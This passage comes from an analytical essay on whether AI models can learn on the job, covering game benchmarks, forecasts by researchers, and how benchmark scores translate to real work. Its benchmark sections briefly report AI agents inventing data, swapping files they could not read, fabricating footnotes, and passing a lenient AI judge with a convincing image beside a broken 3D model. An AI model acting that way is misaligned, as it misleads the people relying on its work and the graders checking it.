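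The learning curves suggest that, in games that repeat exactly, students changed their approach between attempts more than agents did. After an attempt that went worse than the previous one, the top three students set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, against 22% for agents. Agents may have stuck with weak plans, as Opus 5 did in one run of a game about fusing gems. After seeing one combination fail, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791.

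The students' 33% is weak evidence, however, because it comes from just 13 recoveries after 39 setbacks. If they had recovered four fewer times, their rate would have been 23%, close to the agents' 22% (52 recoveries after 238 setbacks). The agents in this comparison were also not the strongest ones, since they used Opus 5 with six simpler set-ups, including the one without memory.

The games that change between attempts test whether a player has learned a rule or only an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when a game stayed the same, but by 2.2 when its surface details changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt in the first case and 3.5 in the second. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even after the menu changed, while the stronger models worked out which flavours the king disliked.

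### Which of the four survey milestones AI has met

**Any new computer game.** Astra's results suggest that AI has met this milestone for turn-based puzzles. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes, so an AI that needs fewer actions than people do should finish within ten minutes of game time. But the milestone requires a randomly selected computer game, and many computer games run in real time. A model that stops to think before each move can solve a puzzle but still fail at a racing game. Nobody appears to have shown that AI can play a random sample of games at novice level after ten minutes.

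The Atari milestone is close but unproven. EfficientZero beat a professional tester on half of the games, and the milestone requires only novice-level play. But EfficientZero used nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes, and Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games partly because earlier programs could make progress on them. A large language model might do better in 20 minutes, but its training data probably included strategy guides, which would break the rule against game-specific knowledge.

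AI can probably learn to recognise a new object from one picture, but there is no clean demonstration of this. In 2015, Lake and colleagues built a program that matched people at recognising an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing one example. Characters on a white page are much easier to recognise than animals in undergrowth. Current image models can often find an object in a new photograph after a single example, but the object, like the platypus, has probably appeared in their training data.

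AI hasn't met the standard for Go, which is to beat the best players after training on no more than 50,000 games. AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games, 98 times that limit, and no published program appears to have succeeded within it.

### What games offer that jobs don't

An agent risks little by testing a strange idea in a game, because it can start again. ARC-AGI-3 even has an undo key, and an agent that loses in Learn2Play begins the next attempt. In a real office, a new hire who stole lunches to test a theory might not get a second chance, and an AI that tested a theory about which invoices it can ignore could cost its employer money.

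Games also give quick, clear scores. An Atari player sees points within seconds, and every attempt in Learn2Play ends with a number. In real work, an insurance claims handler might wait three months to find out whether a settlement was too generous. In a six-month trial, the handler could apply that lesson to new claims, but the trial would end just as the results of those claims began to arrive. An AI doing the same job would wait just as long for results, even though it works faster.

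The rules of a game stay fixed while the player learns them. ARC Prize says its games are deterministic and closed-ended, so the same action in the same situation always gives the same result. Even the changing games in Learn2Play keep the same underlying rules. In an office, a method that worked in March may fail in June because the software has changed or the client has a new manager, and the learner has to notice that what they learned no longer applies.

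The last advantage is that games are easy to repeat. AlphaGo could play a hundred million games because each one used only a little electricity. An agent at the Dutch call centre gets at most 7,000 calls in six months, and every one involves a real customer. Programs that need 100,000 actions to learn a video game can't get that many customers without working in many places at once. Astra needs far less practice, so this limit matters less for it than for EfficientZero. However, Astra's notes and reasoning only had to stay useful for one short game, while in a job they would have to stay useful for months.

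## Judging whether learning on the job needs a new method

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games with the help of good notes, without any change to its weights. If longer sessions and better notes are enough for a model to learn through six months of office work, forecasters could predict when AI will learn as well as people mostly by extending present trends. But if the job needs a method that nobody has invented yet, the date depends on when somebody invents it, which is hard to predict from trends in existing models.

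*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nothing passes from a model's context window to its weights. Developers can try to get more out of the context window, or they can build a way to update the weights from experience.

### Five ways a deployed model could learn a job

The simplest approach is to keep everything in the context window. Suppose an office worker reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens. That comes to 5 million tokens over six months (125 working days), so a window of one to two million tokens would fill up after 25 to 50 days. By this estimate, windows only need to become a few times longer to hold six months of work. But an AI would fill them faster, because its own reasoning also takes up space. Video also takes up far more space than text, as Patel notes in the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning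 on the job*.

In principle, the model keeps everything in its context window, but its performance tends to drop as inputs get longer. Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Long contexts also cost more to run, because the software stores intermediate results for every token. When the session ends, the model loses everything in the window. Patel writes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that when he worked on essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs, improved once he had shown it his own rewrites, and were as bad as before in the next session.

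Written notes survive the session, and software can search them for passages to add to later inputs, which researchers call retrieval. Storing notes costs very little, but anything nobody wrote down is lost. Patel's coding assistant, Claude Code, often undid improvements they had worked out together because its summary of the session had left out the reason for them. Notes can also mislead a model. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 treats notes at the start of its window as important even when they are irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignores irrelevant notes. The post predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

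The best evidence that notes help comes from the short games of Learn2Play Bench, where Claude Opus 5 improved only when it could keep files. One start-up, Devotion AI Labs, is trying a variant in which a second model learns how a company works and rewrites prompts before they reach the main model. The start-up's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, told Tech.eu that he sees the problem mainly as one of design and deployment, not necessarily as a basic limit of the models (*Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI*, 2026).

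Developers could also train the experience into the weights. For example, they could fine-tune the model every week on the AI's work and its supervisor's corrections. The model might then keep habits that are hard to put into words, and these would take up no room in the context window. With LoRA, the extra weights for one customer need about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. They work for small changes, but they couldn't turn a model trained for one subject into an expert in a completely different one.

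Forgetting is still a problem for this approach. The model that O'Neill and colleagues tested did much better with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact trained into its weights. So notes currently work better than training for plain facts. The case for training rests on skills, but we don't have an equally clean comparison for those.

Giving each customer a private copy of all the weights is expensive, because a data centre normally loads one set of weights and uses it for thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when writing more than 2,400 answers at the same time. One person using a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. If computing made up the whole price, a $50 subscription would become $5,000. A large company could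 have enough requests to run a private copy efficiently, but a small one would probably have to use LoRA.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model tries something and gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers already do this before release, on tasks that software can score. A deployed model could keep training this way on the results of its real work.

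The difficulty is getting enough reliable scores. A model that trains on its own ratings of its letters to customers may drift towards whatever those ratings favour, such as long apologies. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. The estimate is rough, but if it were right, a model would need ten million cases to learn what a claims handler learns from ten.

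Companies have begun to sell this kind of retraining. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory, a start-up, had opened its platform to the public. Customers connect an open-weight model to their work software and collect data on its performance, and the platform retrains the model automatically. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, uses it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Trajectory has raised $45 million, which is evidence of demand but not of how fast its models learn. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, another start-up, Engram, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

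Google's researchers have tried to design models that update their own weights from experience. Their Titans design (December 2024) puts a small memory network beside a frozen main model, and the small network adjusts its weights immediately when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to a hierarchy of layers, where fast layers change immediately and slow ones stay stable so that new lessons don't overwrite old ones. Such a model can keep the gist of its experience without storing every token, but a fixed number of fast weights can't hold every detail of a history that keeps growing. A company would also have to train and test the new design at full size before using it to replace models that already work.

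HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests measured how well it remembered, not whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubts that it is enough. Liu adds that people still have to supply tidy training data, whereas a human-level learner would gather its own and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Trajectory's customers have a milder form of this problem, since someone still has to decide what counts as good work.

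### Whether feedback can accumulate

Patel developed his argument over several essays, starting with his own attempts to build AI tools for his podcast. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. He kept hiring people for this work because they improved with feedback and the models didn't. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

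He compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student play once, make a mistake, and leave written instructions for the next student, who has also never played. No set of instructions would let the last student play well on the first attempt. The comparison somewhat understates the ability of language models, which have already had a great deal of general training. A closer comparison might be an experienced saxophonist who joins the same band every night with no memory of the night before and reads the band's notes before going on stage. That player would do fairly well from the first night, but it is unclear whether the notes could ever replace six months of playing together.

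In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt accepts much of this but thinks the gap is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he says they are improving at both. He also thinks something else limited models on most useful tasks at the time. Coding agents failed at work that took people three hours because they got confused, not because they couldn't remember the previous week. If he was right, poor learning should become a more common reason for failure as models overcome their other weaknesses.

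Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and thinks true continual learning will eventually arrive as a new type of AI. The Learn2Play results support him for lessons that fit into a sentence, such as which flavours a king dislikes, but they are much weaker evidence about an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. Patel's 5 out of 10 is weak evidence too, since it is one person's rating of models from early 2025.

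### Training skills one at a time

AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments, each of which trains a model in a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025) also argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending makes little sense if human-level learning is close. A model that could learn Excel at work wouldn't need the practice, and if models will keep needing it, AGI isn't near.

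Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day, so building a training program for each of them is impractical.

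Training some skills once for everybody makes sense, and Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. His inference from spending is also weaker than it looks. A company that expected a human-level learner in 2029 could still sell a model that was good at Excel in 2026 and use the money for research. The spending is evidence against human-level learning within a year or two, but it gives little help in judging whether such learning will arrive in 2029 or 2035.

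Some people who expect fast progress reply that today's training only has to produce an AI that can do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in his comment on Patel's first essay. He gave a 50% chance that an AI would be a superhuman coder by early 2028. AI research would then speed up, and speed up again once AI did all of it, so a method that would normally arrive in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. Fitting about five years of progress into one requires research to go five times as fast, on average, from the moment the coder appears. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar case. It predicts that the shortage of data will slow progress, but argues that a superhuman AI researcher could design an algorithm that needs far less data.

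Patel finds this very implausible. He asks how an automated researcher that can't learn as well as a child could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. But researchers can build a system with an ability they lack, as the programmers of chess computers did. AI research also suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can test an idea on a small model within hours and score the result. The Rio Times describes an early example in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from such a small change suggests that the small model already had much of the ability.

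Kokotajlo's argument is weakest on testing. An algorithm for learning on the job has to work over months in real offices, so testing it there takes months, however fast the coding is. An automated researcher could use simulated offices, but then the result would depend on how realistic they were. Like Kokotajlo, Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, but his 50% date for "things going crazy" was around 2032.

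### Jobs that nobody can rehearse

In a June 2026 essay, Patel asks why models have improved so much faster at coding than at using a computer with a screen and mouse, as a person does. Software can check both kinds of task. He attributes the difference to what he calls "grindability", or how easily a model can repeat a task under identical conditions. A thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a program and try to add the same feature. They can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

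Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack to train AI, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies itself. This approach doesn't work for jobs like fighting a lawsuit, running an election campaign or starting a business. Nobody can repeat the same case, campaign or business a thousand times and compare the results, and each attempt may take years. A model has to learn these jobs from a small amount of real experience, as people do.

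Slow progress in computer use is weaker evidence than it seems that learning on the job needs a new method. In 2025 the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken predicted that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes and it would collect the receipts, chase missing invoices and submit the form. Patel gave this even odds by 2028. In June 2026 he was still asking why progress had been so slow, so by his account their prediction looked unlikely to come true. But he also mentions other likely causes, including a shortage of good training data with images. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the evidence further. The puzzles use small grids of coloured cells, which are much simpler than a tax office's website, but the results show that a model can sometimes learn to operate something new without rehearsing it a thousand times.

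According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to make progress and learn within a session. Poor sample efficiency in training wouldn't matter much, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If six months of work fitted into the model's context window, its weights might never need to change after training.

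The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 is the strongest evidence for this bet, since the private games were new to the models. Opus 5's poor result on an unusual game in the Witness test is evidence against it. Patel also reads Amodei's remark about context length as a hint that skill on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones. In his December essay, he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that RL would need about a million times as much computing to produce a gain like that between two generations of GPT. If Ord is right, the bet could become unaffordable, though he based his estimate on only a few public charts.

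Some well-known researchers think the companies are taking the wrong approach altogether. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in training is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. They call synthetic training data "a big mistake". Dupoux, LeCun and Malik reach a similar conclusion by studying how people and animals learn. They propose a system that learns both by watching and by acting, and switches between the two on its own.

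The big world hypothesis is a good argument that a worker must keep learning. It doesn't show that the learning has to happen in a model's weights, because a model that updates its notes every day is also revising its approximation of the world. To rule out notes, Sutton and Javed would need to show that text can't hold what a worker learns on the job.

The two also disagree with most of the field about how hard the problem is. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas that he and his colleagues already have, so it is possible to believe that AI needs a new method and still expect it soon. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, are more cautious. They write that the field still lacks a theory of when and why continual learning fails, and they offer one for a simplified network. Curing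 forgetting also might not be enough, since *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems.

### Dates from individual researchers

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks that present methods will "go some distance and then peter out". He imagines releasing a system like a very bright 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. In an interview published on 25 November 2025, Patel asked him when a system could learn as well as a human (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His answer appears below with the other dated forecasts.

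| Forecaster and date | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | By 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | 50% chance of the same kind of learning | By the end of 2028 |
| Sutskever, interviewed by Patel, November 2025 | "5 to 20" years to a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
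| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning "may take another 5 to 10 years" | About 2030 to 2036 |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | During 2026 |

Only Patel's first forecast and Kokotajlo's are directly comparable, because both give a 50% date for roughly the same event. Sutskever attached no probabilities to his range, so treating 2030 and 2045 as its 10% and 90% points adds an assumption. Patel's December range may start from that month or from the first products he expected in 2026, so its end is uncertain by a year. The range is consistent with his earlier date of 2032. Sutskever and Douglas work for companies that benefit if investors believe their forecasts.

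Douglas made his prediction for Guo and Gil's *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025), a No Priors podcast episode from 19 December 2025. By early December 2026 it had not come true on any strict interpretation. In August, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. On 2 December, Tech.eu reported that the models companies use still don't learn continuously from what their staff know, and that people have to guide them repeatedly, as if they were new employees. The article is about a start-up selling a remedy, so it isn't neutral, but November's self-editing model, whose gains didn't carry over between sessions, supports the same conclusion.

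Douglas's prediction is defensible on a looser reading. Agents that keep notes improved a lot in 2026, and any company can now pay Trajectory to retrain an open-weight model on feedback from its work. Someone who only wanted an assistant that remembers corrections might be satisfied. Nobody can score the prediction properly, because "satisfying" has no agreed meaning.

A small prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, had better terms. A "yes" required a major new idea that worked for general language models. Simple scaling didn't count, nor did papers that only claimed good results. In October 2025, its 12 traders put the chance at 39%. But better learning from context did count, so a "yes" might provide little evidence about Patel's test.

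### What a forecaster should watch for

The most useful evidence would be a six-month learning curve from one real job. If an AI with frozen weights and good notes keeps improving into the sixth month, as new call-centre agents do, Lambert and the AI companies are probably right that no new method is needed. If it stops improving after two weeks while new hires keep improving, Patel's case becomes much stronger. A fresh copy of the model should do the same work at the end for comparison, as in the 50-workplace trial.

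Researchers could also give two copies of a model the same three months of work, let one keep notes, and train the other on records of that work. If the trained copy then did clearly better on new cases, that would show that notes lose something important. Equal performance would suggest that the saxophone comparison doesn't apply to office work.

Progress in jobs that are hard to simulate matters more than higher coding scores. If models trained mostly on code and office software become good at negotiating or running a small business, the companies' training is generalising. If each new ability appears only after the companies have bought practice environments for it, Patel is right about how the models improve. Lower spending on these environments would be a good sign of human-level learning only if the models kept improving at unfamiliar work.

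Customers' behaviour may show whether AI is learning on the job, even if companies don't publish that information. In August 2026, Patel could start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's, because neither had learned anything he would lose. Once an AI has learned a job, replacing it will be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. If businesses keep a worse or more expensive model for that reason, learning on the job has begun to matter, although they might also be reluctant to switch because they would lose a good set of notes.

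In *AI 2027*, companies retrain models on their work every week in early 2027, and a more elegant method replaces this later that year. Kokotajlo had already moved his dates back by a year when he replied to Patel, so a delay to 2028 wouldn't count against him. But if models still start every job as beginners a year after AI becomes a superhuman coder, his reason for expecting the missing method so soon will have proved wrong.

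## Working out what a benchmark score means for real work

According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the best AI models in February 2026 matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval and 4% of those in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks consist of paid computer work, and human experts graded both by comparing the AI's work with a professional's. GDPval has mostly research and writing tasks from office jobs, while the Remote Labor Index has freelance projects such as 3D models and animated advertisements.

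An employer couldn't use either score directly to predict how much work a model would save. A forecaster who takes high scores at face value may also underestimate how much AI still has to learn on the job, because benchmarks often supply the information that a new employee spends months learning.

### From a score to time saved

Suppose an accounting firm writes 100 client reports a month, each taking an accountant an hour, and a model scores 80% on a report-writing benchmark. The firm can estimate how well the model would do in deployment in five steps. The numbers are invented, but a real firm could measure its own in a small trial.

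1. Check whether the tasks resemble the job. If 30 of the reports require phone calls to clients and the benchmark includes no calls, the score applies only to the other 70. At 80%, the model would get 56 of them right.
2. Check whether the benchmark supplies context that a worker would have to find. If the model sometimes picks the wrong file from the firm's folders, and this spoils a tenth of the good reports, about 50 remain.
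3. Check who did the grading. If an automatic scorer did, and an experienced accountant would reject 40% of what it accepts, about 30 remain.
4. Add the cost of briefing, checking and correction. Say briefing and checking take 15 minutes for each of the 70 reports. Of the 40 bad ones, 20 take 20 minutes to repair and 20 take an hour to redo. With the 30 reports that accountants write themselves, the total is about 74 hours, a saving of 26%.
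5. Decide how often failure is tolerable. If the checker misses four of the 40 bad reports, and each costs ten hours to put right once a client has noticed, the firm spends more time than it did without the model. The accountants' own mistakes belong in this comparison too.

A simpler rule works when people have to redo rejected work from the beginning. If a task takes a person *h* minutes, briefing and checking take *b* and *c*, and people accept a share *q* of the model's attempts, then the model saves time when

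*q* > (*b* + *c*) / *h*

If briefing a model and checking its work takes 15 minutes per task, the model must succeed on more than 25% of one-hour tasks to save time, but on more than 75% of 20-minute tasks. A model with a low score can therefore be useful for long tasks that are quick to check, while even a high score may not be enough for short ones.

Checking an AI's work can take more time than the AI saves. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 freelancers with four AI agents on 16 tasks, such as analysing attendance data and designing a logo. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse. They sometimes invented data, or replaced a file they couldn't read with a different one. Freelancers who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24% faster, while those who handed the work over to AI were 18% slower,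 largely because they had to check and debug the results. The freelancers chose their own tools, so differences between the people and their tasks may partly explain these changes in speed. The agents are also more than a year old.

### How errors add up over a long task

A model has to avoid ruinous mistakes all the way through a task. Suppose each step is independent and a single failure spoils the result. A model that succeeds on 98% of steps would complete a 50-step task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to succeed on about 99.8% of steps. Small improvements per step can have large effects. Raising the success rate per step from 97% to 98.2% raises the completion rate from 22% to 40%.

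People can limit the damage from a model's errors by checking its work partway through. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates how many steps a model can take between checks as log *R* / log *p*, rounded down, where *p* is the success rate per step and *R* is the required chance of completing all those steps without an error. If *p* is 98% and *R* is 80%, someone has to check every 11 steps. A task twice as long needs about twice as many checks.

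Models can also notice and fix their own mistakes. If a model fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 2% to 2% × (1 − *r*). The completion rate for 50 steps rises from 36% to 61% if the model fixes half its errors, to 82% if it fixes 80% of them, and to 95% if it fixes 95% of them.

However, a model can't fix an error it doesn't detect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, which researchers adjusted until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the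 3D file and inspect the geometry, and AI is still weak at operating that kind of software. Even so, the researchers found that results improved when a second AI criticised each draft and the first one revised it.

The assumption that steps are independent is often wrong. Suppose a model fails 64% of tasks every time because it can't operate the software they need, and completes the rest every time. Its average score is 36%, but trying again doesn't help. If each attempt instead had an independent 36% chance of success, three attempts at a task would produce at least one success 74% of the time. Forecasters can distinguish these cases by running each task several times.

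On the Remote Labor Index, models didn't do worse on projects that had taken people longer, although a constant error rate per step would normally make longer projects harder. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models can't do properly. Long runs bring other problems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a simulated vending business in which every model tested had some runs that went wrong and never recovered.

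In Liang's model, the human effort a task needs grows in proportion to its length, because the AI keeps needing help with the same share of decisions. If that share is 30%, it needs help with 300 of 1,000 decisions. If the AI learned from each answer, so that the chance of needing help on decision *t* was 1/*t*, it would need help with only seven or eight. Liang considers continual learning the most likely reason the model's main conclusion would be wrong.

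### Three explanations for the gap

High scores can coexist with modest effects at work for three reasons:

- **Missing ability.** The model can't do some part of the job, such as noticing that a client's figures look odd.
- **Weak measurement.** The score misstates how well the model does the tasks in the benchmark, for example because the grader is too lenient.
- **Slow adoption.** The model could do the work, but organisations don't use it or haven't changed their routines to benefit from it.

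Slow adoption doesn't delay when human-level learning becomes feasible, but if AI lacks a needed ability, that might delay it by years. If the benchmark measures ability poorly, the forecaster has misjudged the starting point.

National productivity statistics can't separate these explanations, because any of them could keep productivity low. It is better to change one thing at a time. If a stricter judge lowers the score for the same work, the original measurement was too generous. If people who already use AI willingly still can't get acceptable work from it, slow adoption isn't the explanation. If better software around the model raises its score, its earlier tools caused some of its apparent lack of ability.

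### The same work under a different judge

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and an automatic scorer tests whether it works. In a real project, the people in charge, called maintainers, decide whether to accept the change.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI solutions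 was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The same code received both grades, so slow adoption can't explain this result. Some rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The style and convention problems may be easy to correct. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review, so the study may understate how useful the agents would be with feedback.

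METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. But the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had held the record. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. A forecaster has good reason to adjust an automatic score downward, but shouldn't assume that the gap between it and the acceptance rate will keep widening.

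Automatic scorers can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that many coding tests check for one particular solution because they were written for a specific change, so a model can fail with code that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Of the 27 problems checked, only one had a solution that the scorer rejected but maintainers would have accepted.

GDPval does not use automatic scoring. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take people about seven hours on average. The best model in 2025 won or tied on just under half of them. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

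Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they criticise what the tasks leave out. Each task supplies the relevant files and states what the client wants. The model doesn't have to search through a messy folder, ask a colleague what the request means or follow the company's unwritten policies. About 5% of the tasks ask about a period that has since passed, so a model with web access may be able to look up what happened.

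Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, mixes in duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. The best model at the time scored 30% on it. Its tasks also come from different jobs, use a different grading method, and went through reviews meant to make them harder for models, so the extra files alone may not account for the gap between 74% and 30%.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a second criticism. It argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation because models matched experts while AI's economic effects stayed small. This criticism is weaker, because GPT-5.2 was only a few months old at the time and companies may not have had time to use it. Margondai and colleagues point out a clearer flaw in claims that models do GDPval tasks a hundred times more cheaply than people. These claims include the cost of computing but leave out the cost of specifying,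 checking and integrating the work.

### When poor tools hide ability

A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, taking 29 hours on average. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI matched the freelancer's quality on six projects (2.5%).

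In the early tests, each model had an hour per project and a computer that lacked much of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham suspected that this held the models back. The researchers then allowed more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so poor tools were probably not the main reason for the low scores at that stage.

By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a way to operate them by mouse and keyboard, and the AI critic. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The older models had run with the old tools, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools. GPT-6 Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that kept its reasoning is still the clearest evidence that software around a model can hide its ability.

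On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and Astra scored 20.8%. Fable's work isn't necessarily twice as good, because the score counts only projects that reach the freelancer's standard. A model that fell slightly short on many projects could double its score with a modest improvement.

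A score of 41.3% on the index doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the projects involve no conversations with clients and no assignments lasting for months. The researchers also chose projects that people can judge by looking or listening, so the index contains far more design and animation than most offices produce.

Cost lowers the practical value of the score further. In July, the researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), while clients had paid freelancers about $600 on average. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, each acceptable result would cost about $363. Neither computing cost includes the time a client would spend finding the acceptable results.

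### Work that models still can't finish

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own employees' work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his job, and the agents failed all three. One agent built a working web page for an economic model, but its predictions were wrong. Another was asked to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, and it made up the footnotes.

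Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data, and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather start again. It did badly on this test of learning from feedback, though the test involved only one article and one editor. Ho gave a 5% chance that AI would do this task well by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

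Epoch then built a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, in which models have to find context and use the same kinds of tools as staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. The score is the share of grading criteria their work met, not the share of tasks they finished. A chart with correct data and good colours but a wrong label might meet most of the criteria and still be impossible to publish.

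Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none, including the two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The best explanation is that the models lack the ability, although the evidence comes from a single small organisation. Slow adoption isn't a good explanation, since Epoch's staff were trying to automate their own work. Weak measurement is a less likely explanation than it would be on an ordinary benchmark, because the graders knew what they needed.

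Open-ended research gives similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents using Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors knew the questions unusually well, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two cases are also too few to establish a failure rate.

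In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample and an objective score. They asked agents to design methods for six AI problems, such as recognising bird species, and compared the results with the best published human results. The agents equalled or beat the human results in 10 of 72 runs, but eight of those successes were on the same problem. Nearly half of the agents' designs matched an existing human design. Each agent had 24 hours on one fairly old chip, so more time or computing power might have helped.

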